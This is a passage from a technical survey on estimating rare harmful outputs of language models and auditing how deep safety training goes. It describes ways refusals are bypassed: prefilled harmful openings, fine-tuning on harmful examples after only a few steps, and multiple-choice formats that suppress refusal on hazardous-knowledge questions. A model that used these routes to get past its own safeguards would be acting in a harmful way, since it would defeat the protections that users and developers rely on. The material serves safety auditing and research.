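The methods so far estimate how often a failure appears in replies to a given prompt, but failures can also be rare because few prompts cause them. If a tester can sample only a fixed number of replies, sampling one reply to each of many prompts gives the best estimate of the average rate across prompts, but finding out how risky a particular prompt is takes many replies to that prompt.

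Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the riskiest prompt that a service will receive from a much smaller test. They call the chance that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. For many distributions, the share of prompts above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises. The expected highest score among n prompts then grows linearly with log n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

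Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 0.0045% among 100 prompts and 0.67% among 1,000. Tenfold more prompts have halved −log p, and the method assumes that this pattern continues:

| Prompts | −log p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 8.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 28.7% |

In a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst prompt would produce a harmful reply about once in 150 attempts. A set of 100,000 prompts is forecast to include one that produces a harmful reply in more than a quarter of attempts.

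Jones and colleagues used a language model to write prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler forecast, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

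The method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the simpler forecast. The method is therefore more useful for warning that risk will grow than for estimating it precisely.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes little compute but misses every other wording. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per prompt and checked each for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. This is encouraging, but a reply can contain the keyword without giving instructions that would work.

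The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, not from someone who keeps changing a request until it works. Angell and colleagues' results on rewording suggest that this difference could matter a great deal.

### Earlier work on rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2025) studied an earlier, more artificial version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, first released in 2024. They considered only greedy decoding, so all the randomness was in the input. They drew each input token independently from a known distribution, such as Spanish words or fragments of code, and tried to estimate how often the model would give a particular token the highest probability.

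"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compared methods on tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running each of three small models on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token, did best overall. The main alternative, activation extrapolation, split the model's internal activations into two parts and treated them as independent. It paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

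Activation extrapolation can estimate a rare token's probability without finding a real input that produces the token. This helps with the rarest tokens, for which importance sampling often finds no such input and gives an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton corrected such zeros with a fit that used the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know in practice.

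Parulekar and Liu's own method also works on activations but breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps with a probability of 10% each. The method had less bias than activation extrapolation, but which of the two scored better depended on how heavily the researchers penalised estimates that were too low. Wu and Hilton's measure of error penalises an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as much as one ten times too high. That may suit a safety test, where a missed danger usually does more harm than a false alarm.

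### Choosing a method

If the expected rate is above about one in 1,000, plain sampling is usually practical and relies on the fewest assumptions. For rarer failures, a tester can use one of the other methods to decide where a large direct sample is worth drawing. Unless the table says otherwise, each error below is the factor by which an estimate typically missed the reference value.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Lowest rate reached | Typical error |
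|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Replies only | 3/p clean replies to bound a rate at p | One in 100,000 with 300,000 clean replies | About 20% after 25 failures |
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | Model weights | 500 to 1,000 replies per prompt, plus the choice of a proposal | About one in 10,000 | 1.2× to 1.4× in the ALE tests, with some misses above 60× |
| ALE, Reichherzer and colleagues | Full token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | About 1,000 labelled replies, plus an unlabelled scan | About one in 100,000 | 1.4×, with some misses of 5× to 8× |
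| Logit-path extrapolation, Pernice and Aranguri | Logits of the model and a less safe variant | Labelled replies at several mixtures | About one in 100,000 | 2.1× for a four-point line in the ALE tests |
| Forecast across prompts, Jones and colleagues | Log-probabilities or many replies per prompt | 100 to 1,000 prompts | Riskiest of 90,000 prompts | Within 10× in 72% of forecasts |
| Search over inputs, Wu and Hilton | Model weights and a known input distribution | 65,536 runs of a small model | One in a billion, for single tokens | Often an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens |

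## Looking for harmful completions kept after safety training

When a model refuses nearly every harmful request, its replies give an auditor little information. Its logits give more, because they include a score for every token the model didn't write. At the first token, they show how much more likely the model is to start refusing than complying. An auditor who also has the base model can see how much safety training changed the probabilities at later positions, and which tokens are still likely under the base model. None of these numbers directly measures whether the model can write a harmful answer.

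### Refusal at the first token

The simplest measure is the log-odds of a refusing first token against a complying one. Suppose safety training raises the logit of "Sorry" in the refusal example from 5 to 9 and leaves "Sure", "The" and "Yes" at 3, 2 and 0. The log-odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" rise from 2 to 6 nats, and the probability of "Sure" falls from 11.4% to 0.25%.

Such a measure can work because chat models begin their refusals in very few ways. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and it began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". For Llama-3 8B Instruct, *SDialog* (2025) reports an average probability of 95% for "I" as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at only 26%.

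Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, subtract the logit of "Sure" from the logit of "I" to get a safety score. One weakness is that "I" can begin "I can help" as well as "I can't". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) instead scores the longer opening "I can't", adding the probabilities of its two apostrophe spellings. It tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 11,000 prompts and labels for the complete replies. About 88% of refusals began with this opening, but its log-probability predicted refusal only moderately well. A randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

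A high refusal score also doesn't prove that the model recognised anything harmful. In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) tested a seven-billion-parameter model before and after safety training, using prompts of random tokens, which are meaningless and therefore harmless. Training had still raised the logits of words that lead to refusals far more than those of other words. The rise was larger when the KL penalty was weaker, and it varied with the position in the reply. It persisted when the researchers removed nearly 2,000 training examples whose replies began with such words.

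The researchers then subtracted the average rise from the logits of the first 20 tokens of each reply. The model's replies beat those of an earlier version in 67% of helpfulness comparisons, up from 59%. Its safety scores stayed high, so part of its preference for refusing apparently had not made it safer.

An auditor can make the same correction. If safety training raised the log-odds of "Sorry" by four nats after a harmful request and by three after random tokens, only one nat of the increase is specific to the request. Harmless requests on similar subjects would be a stricter control, since random tokens don't resemble anything a user would send.

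### Safety training and the first few tokens

To see what safety training changed further into a harmful reply, Qi and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 without working safeguards answer the 330 requests. They then compared the next-token distributions of two chat models with those of their base models at each position in the answers. The KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

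The refusal example is an extreme case. If training adds four nats to "Sorry" at the first position and changes nothing else, the trained model diverges from its base by 0.16 nats at that position and by zero at all later ones. If a reply begins with "Sure" anyway, the trained model continues it exactly as the base model would. Many known attacks exploit shallow alignment by getting some harmful text into the reply, which the model then tends to continue.

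Qi and colleagues also tested whether a good opening is enough to make a base model look safe. They supplied the first words of the reply and let two base models write the rest. The table gives the share of harmful replies:

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

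These base models had no safety training, so they must have learned from ordinary text that an apology usually leads to a refusal. A possible shortcut for safety training is therefore to make only the opening of a refusal likely, because the model already tends to complete it.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training doesn't correct this. People who write example replies almost never write one that starts to give harmful instructions and then refuses. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes the model's own replies, and once nearly all of them begin with a refusal, harmful beginnings are too rare to be penalized.

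The table is strong evidence that the shortcut exists. The divergence curve is weaker evidence that safety training uses it, because Lin and colleagues found a similar decline on ordinary requests. Comparing the curve with one for harmless answers of the same length would show how much of the decline is due to safety training.

### Why later refusal tokens teach little

A refusal in the training data may be hundreds of tokens long, and supervised fine-tuning trains on all of them, but the later tokens have little effect. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute this to what they call "autoregressive consistency", a model's tendency to continue a reply in the direction it has already taken.

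The argument follows from the gradient of supervised fine-tuning, which pushes up the logit of each target token by one minus its current probability. If a base model begins with "Sorry" only 11.4% of the time, but then gives the next three tokens of the refusal probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the push is 0.89 on "Sorry" and only 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20 on the others. The example therefore mostly trains the model to start the refusal, because the model already predicts the rest well once the refusal has begun.

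Lyu and colleagues turned this into a theorem for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They assume that after some position the base model gives each next token of the training reply a probability above 1 − ε. The gradients from those later positions are then at most proportional to the square root of ε, and the trained model stays close to the base model at those positions. The same reasoning applies to the harmful answers that DPO makes less likely. If the base model gives the later tokens of a harmful answer high probability, a training step hardly changes those probabilities.

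Real models meet the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two Llama base models gave to the tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The averages rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. At that level the push is still half its maximum, so the theorem can't account for the whole effect. They argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are equally good. This is reasonable, since much of the remaining push probably teaches the model to prefer one wording of a refusal to another, which doesn't make it safer.

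The theorem also limits the learning rate and the number of steps together, so it covers only runs in which the weights don't move far. Developers can change the result by changing the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used 200 unsafe replies to compare standard DPO with a version that presents its training data in stages. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression of the unsafe tokens was 3.3 on the paper's scale with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. Shallow alignment is therefore a common result of current training methods, not a fixed property of language models, so an auditor has to measure it for each model.

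### Tokens the base model still favours

KL divergence gives one number per position and doesn't identify the tokens responsible. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, proposed looking at base-favoured tokens, which are tokens with a higher probability under the base model than under the safety-trained one. They regard these tokens as signs that safety training is incomplete. For replies to harmful requests that didn't start with a refusal, and for ordinary replies, they counted:

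| Position in the reply | Harmful requests | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| First three tokens | 45 | 30 |
| From about the fifteenth token | 35 | 25 |

The KL divergence between a safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B and its base model also fell, from about 1.8 nats early in the reply to about 0.5 later.

These counts are hard to interpret. They come from comparing a Llama 3.1 base model with an instruction-tuned Llama 3, so some differences may come from the change of generation rather than from safety training. The counts must also cover only a short list of candidates, because far more than 45 tokens in a vocabulary of about 128,000 would normally meet the definition. In the refusal example, adding four nats to "Sorry" makes "Sure", "The" and "Yes" all base-favoured, although "The" may be harmless.

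Bach and colleagues' list of the most frequent base-favoured tokens consists mainly of punctuation, formatting and common words. They take this as a sign that safety training changes a model's general style and is incomplete. A simpler reading is that chat models format their text differently from base models. In either case, a long list of such tokens doesn't show that the model retains harmful content.

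The measure also misses harmful text that safety training left unchanged, the case that should worry an auditor most. If training had no effect on the middle of a harmful answer, both models would give its tokens the same probabilities, and none would be base-favoured. A low count of base-favoured tokens can therefore mean either that training worked or that it had no effect.

There is some evidence that base-favoured tokens matter collectively. Bach and colleagues applied logit-diff amplification to these tokens alone, lowering their logits at every step in proportion to the difference between the models. In a stress test, the share of harmful replies fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while most scores on ordinary benchmarks moved by less than two points. But the change also raised the divergence from the base model to 6–10 nats per token, and an intervention that large can't show which of the affected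 tokens were responsible for the drop in harmful replies.

### Three steps with a safer model

If refusal depends mainly on the opening, a safer model should be able to write the opening and leave the rest to an unsafe one. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this with AlignBeam, a method that changes neither model's weights. At each of the first few steps, AlignBeam blends the next-token probabilities of the two models:

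p(v) = α × p_safe(v) + (1 − α) × p_unsafe(v)

If the unsafe model gives "Sorry" 11.4% and the safe one 99.65%, then α = 0.85 brings "Sorry" to 86.4%. (The real method also translates tokens between the two vocabularies, builds three candidate replies and has a language model pick the safest.)

Chawla and colleagues used a small instruction-tuned Qwen model to guide the base model Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The base model alone refused 17.5% of them. Choosing among candidates with different first tokens raised the refusal rate to 30.4%, and adding three steps of blending raised it to 92.7%. Going beyond six steps added only about four points on AdvBench and a second benchmark combined.

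Only part of the gain comes from the guide's safety training. When the researchers replaced the guide with its base version, the system still refused between about 25% and 52% of harmful requests, depending on the benchmark. The safety-trained guide added roughly 25 points to that. Blending also raised refusals of harmless requests from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest, which tests for this problem.

Three steps of guidance aren't always enough either. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, guided for six steps, began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, so the researchers guided it for 20. Their main measure counts a reply as a refusal if it contains certain phrases, so it could easily count a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal. For most of the models tested, the result supports the claim that the opening largely decides whether a reply is a refusal, but the DeepSeek case shows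 that judging a reply by its opening alone can be misleading.

### Refusal tokens during later fine-tuning

Many companies let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples and measured how its next-token distributions changed at each position in the response. The distributions changed most at the first few positions. The model complied with 1.5% of harmful test requests before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

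The gradient also explains this. A safety-trained model gives the first token of a harmful answer a very low probability, so the gradient on that token's logit is close to its maximum size. In the refusal example, where "Sure" has a probability of 0.25%, its size would be 0.9975. Once the harmful answer has begun, the remaining tokens are already fairly likely, so their gradients are smaller.

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model on the instruct model's replies to harmful questions, to identify refusal tokens. They defined "safety tokens" as the 50 tokens whose probability was higher in the instruct model by the largest average amount. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also "or", "can" and a comma.

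During fine-tuning on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, the model's average confidence in these tokens fell along with its safety rate. This is a correlation in a single model, and harmful training could lower both without one causing the other.

They therefore also changed the tokens' logits directly in the base model and measured its compliance with harmful requests:

| Change at every step | Safety tokens | Random tokens |
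|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Add 5 to the logits | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Block the tokens | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Raising the odds of the safety tokens nearly eliminated compliance, so these tokens can clearly steer a reply. The comparison with random tokens is less convincing than it looks, because most random tokens are so improbable that multiplying their odds by 148 would rarely change the text. Blocking all 50 safety tokens raised compliance by only eight points. This suggests that the model has other ways of refusing, so the paper's conclusion that it fails to find alternatives seems too strong.

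Hu and colleagues' measure detects a change that a tester looking for particular words in the replies might miss. They fine-tuned a model on harmful replies that began with "I can help" instead of "Sure", and the logit of "Sure" still rose significantly. Training on one complying opening apparently makes others more likely too. But their score uses "I" as the refusing token, and this training presumably raises its logit as well. The difference between the two logits may therefore fall by less than the change in behaviour would suggest.

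Hu and colleagues use the score to filter training data. For each example, they estimate from the gradients whether training on it would lower the score, and they remove the worst examples. This kept compliance with harmful requests below 6% in their tests. The score is therefore good enough to flag damaging data, though it predicts a model's response to a particular request much less reliably.

### Harmful words inside a model that refuses

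Two models that refuse harmful requests equally often can still differ internally. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of Qwen1.5 models at three sizes. One model in each pair received only safety training, on 1,000 examples. The other was first trained on 1,000 harmful replies and then received the same safety training. Both models in each pair complied with less than 0.5% of 320 harmful test requests.

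DANGERLENS builds on the logit lens, which uses the numbers at an intermediate layer to score every token in the vocabulary as if that layer were the last. DANGERLENS also estimates how the remaining layers would transform those numbers. At four points in each refusal, it lists the 20 highest-scoring tokens at each layer. A language model then counts the tokens that name a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, without information about which of the two models each token came from.

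For example, the 4-billion-parameter model previously trained on harmful examples refused two requests while "credentials" and "phishing" appeared among its internal tokens. Neither word was in the request or the refusal. After the researchers trained the model on 200 more harmful examples, it complied with both requests and used those words.

Yang and colleagues selected these examples from 800 prompts, and the average effect is small. In the middle and later layers, the 4-billion-parameter model with the harmful past had 0.106 more harmful words per list of 20 than its partner, or about one extra word in every nine or ten lists. The gap peaked at 0.255 near the middle of the network. For the largest model, the gap was negative in two of eight categories of harm, including cyber abuse.

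The gap also depends on the step that DANGERLENS adds to the logit lens. In one training run per model size, the plain logit lens gave gaps of −0.006, 0.052 and 0.035 from the smallest model to the largest, while DANGERLENS gave 0.111, 0.121 and 0.100. An auditor using only the plain lens might have found almost no gap.

It's also unclear what the words mean, because a model has to represent "phishing" in some way to recognise a request for help with phishing. Yang and colleagues had the judge separate words for harmful means from words for recognising danger, but the judge saw only the request and the word, and a single word can fit both categories. Human annotators confirmed that 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms were relevant to their requests. This supports the judge's assessments of relevance, but it doesn't show that the model could use the concept to write instructions.

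More harmful training gave a behavioural test of the same pairs, similar to a relearning test. These are the rates of compliance, averaged over three runs:

| Size and past training | Before | After 200 harmful examples | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, safety only | 0.2% | 18.5% | 26.7% |
| 0.5 billion, harmful then safety | 0.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% |
| 4 billion, safety only | 0.2% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
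| 4 billion, harmful then safety | 0.0% | 44.8% | 41.0% |
| 7 billion, safety only | 0.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| 7 billion, harmful then safety | 0.0% | 47.3% | 51.5% |

The models that were harmful before safety training stopped refusing sooner than the others, most clearly at 4 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the early gap is smaller than the variation between runs. The table is better evidence than the word counts that models with equal refusal rates can still differ, although all the models come from one fairly old family.

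A model's internal state can also differ between harmful and harmless text when its output doesn't. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies. The model's internal state at that marker clearly separated harmful replies from harmless ones, and the separation improved as the replies got longer. The state at the reply's own tokens separated them much less clearly. So an auditor who finds no sign of refusal in the logits deep inside a harmful reply can't conclude that the model hasn't detected the harm.

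### Compliance, wording and knowledge

A first token such as "Sure" shows at most that the model has begun to comply. In their experiments with forced openings, Wang and colleagues had a separate model judge whether each reply was a refusal and, independently, whether it was harmful. When a base model answered unsafe prompts without refusing, the judge labelled 62% of its replies as harmful with no forced opening, 69% after "Okay" and 77% after "Sure" and a comma. The figure was 1% when a blank line came before "Okay". The harmful label also covered replies that only began to comply or repeated the request, so even 77% overstates how often the model supplied anything useful.

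Incoherent replies create a similar gap, because a model can fail to give a usable answer without refusing. Chawla and colleagues' base Llama model refused 16.9% of harmful requests, but the benchmarks' own judges rated 49.1% of its replies as safe, largely because many of the replies that weren't refusals were repetitive or made no sense.

A refusal is not evidence that a model doesn't know the answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on WMDP questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, asking each question in open form and as multiple choice. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even when they refused the open one most of the time. Their accuracy was about the same on questions they usually refused in open form as on questions they never refused.

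In the multiple-choice format, Llama assigned a probability below 1% to the token that usually starts a refusal, on questions it mostly refused in the open format. The instruction to answer with a letter caused most of the change. Switching off ten attention heads that promote the answer letters lowered the correct letter's probability from 77% to about 65% and raised the refusal token's to about 5%. This is direct evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the effect was modest, and weaker still in Qwen.

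Epifantsev and colleagues' results therefore show that a probability measured with one wording can't set a limit for all others. An auditor might find that a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.25% after an open question, and miss that the same model answers "B" when the question is multiple choice. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of dangerous knowledge, because a model can get some WMDP questions right from clues in the options, and picking a letter is much easier than writing instructions.

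A negligible probability also doesn't show that the weights have lost an ability. Wang and colleagues' retrained model had almost stopped writing "Okay", but it could still reason when a response began with that word. The logits at the first position show how likely the model is to begin a response in a particular way, but contain little information about what would follow.

### What a 0.25% "Sure" supports

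Suppose an auditor uses the logits of the safety-trained model in the refusal example to calculate next-token probabilities of 99.65% for "Sorry", 0.25% for "Sure", 0.09% for "The" and 0.01% for "Yes". For this request and system prompt, the model would begin about one reply in 400 with "Sure" at a temperature of 1 without truncation. At a temperature of 2, that share would rise to 4.6%. If the auditor also has the base model's logits, they can calculate that training raised the log-odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by four nats.

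The auditor doesn't yet know how often the model gives a harmful answer. With the same invented rates of harmful continuations as before, it would do so 0.35% of the time. The earlier model that was rewarded for whole harmless replies began six times as many replies with "Sure" but would give a harmful answer only 0.24% of the time. Judging the two models by their first tokens would therefore make the more dangerous one look safer.

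The auditor next samples what follows each opening and judges whether it is harmful. Most of the samples should be continuations of "Sorry", because nearly all replies begin that way and some may apologise and then comply. All other openings together make up 0.35% of replies, so they can add at most 0.35% to the overall harmful rate. If 300 sampled continuations of "Sorry" are all harmless, the harmful rate after that opening could still be 1%. If 3,000 are all harmless, the limit falls to about 0.1%. Adding the 0.35% for other openings, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.45% of replies to this request are harmful.

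This limit applies to only one request. To draw conclusions about the subject in general, the auditor would have to repeat the measurement with other wordings and formats, including multiple choice.

If the provider withholds logits, sampling can still answer the most practical question. Ten thousand replies would include about 35 harmful ones, enough to estimate the rate to within about 17%. About 25 replies would begin with "Sure", so the auditor could also get a rough idea of what follows it. Other claims become much harder to check:

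| Claim about the model | Evidence needed | Without logits |
|---|---|---|
| It begins one reply in 400 with "Sure" | First-token probabilities | Possible with several thousand replies |
| Its harmful rate for this request is about 0.35% | Judged replies | Possible with about 10,000 replies |
| One particular harmful text has a probability of one in a billion | Log-probability of that text | Not practical |
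| Training added four nats to "Sorry" | First-token probabilities of the model and its base | Possible by sampling, if the provider also offers the base model |
| Training changed later positions too | Divergence from the base on harmful text | Not possible |
| Harmful concepts remain active during a refusal | Internal activations | Not possible, and logits alone wouldn't be enough |
| The weights have lost the knowledge | A relearning test | Possible only if the provider allows fine-tuning |

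A provider could itself run the tests in the table and publish the results. An outside auditor would then have to trust the provider's choice of harmful text, base model and judge, unless the provider let someone independent repeat the measurements.
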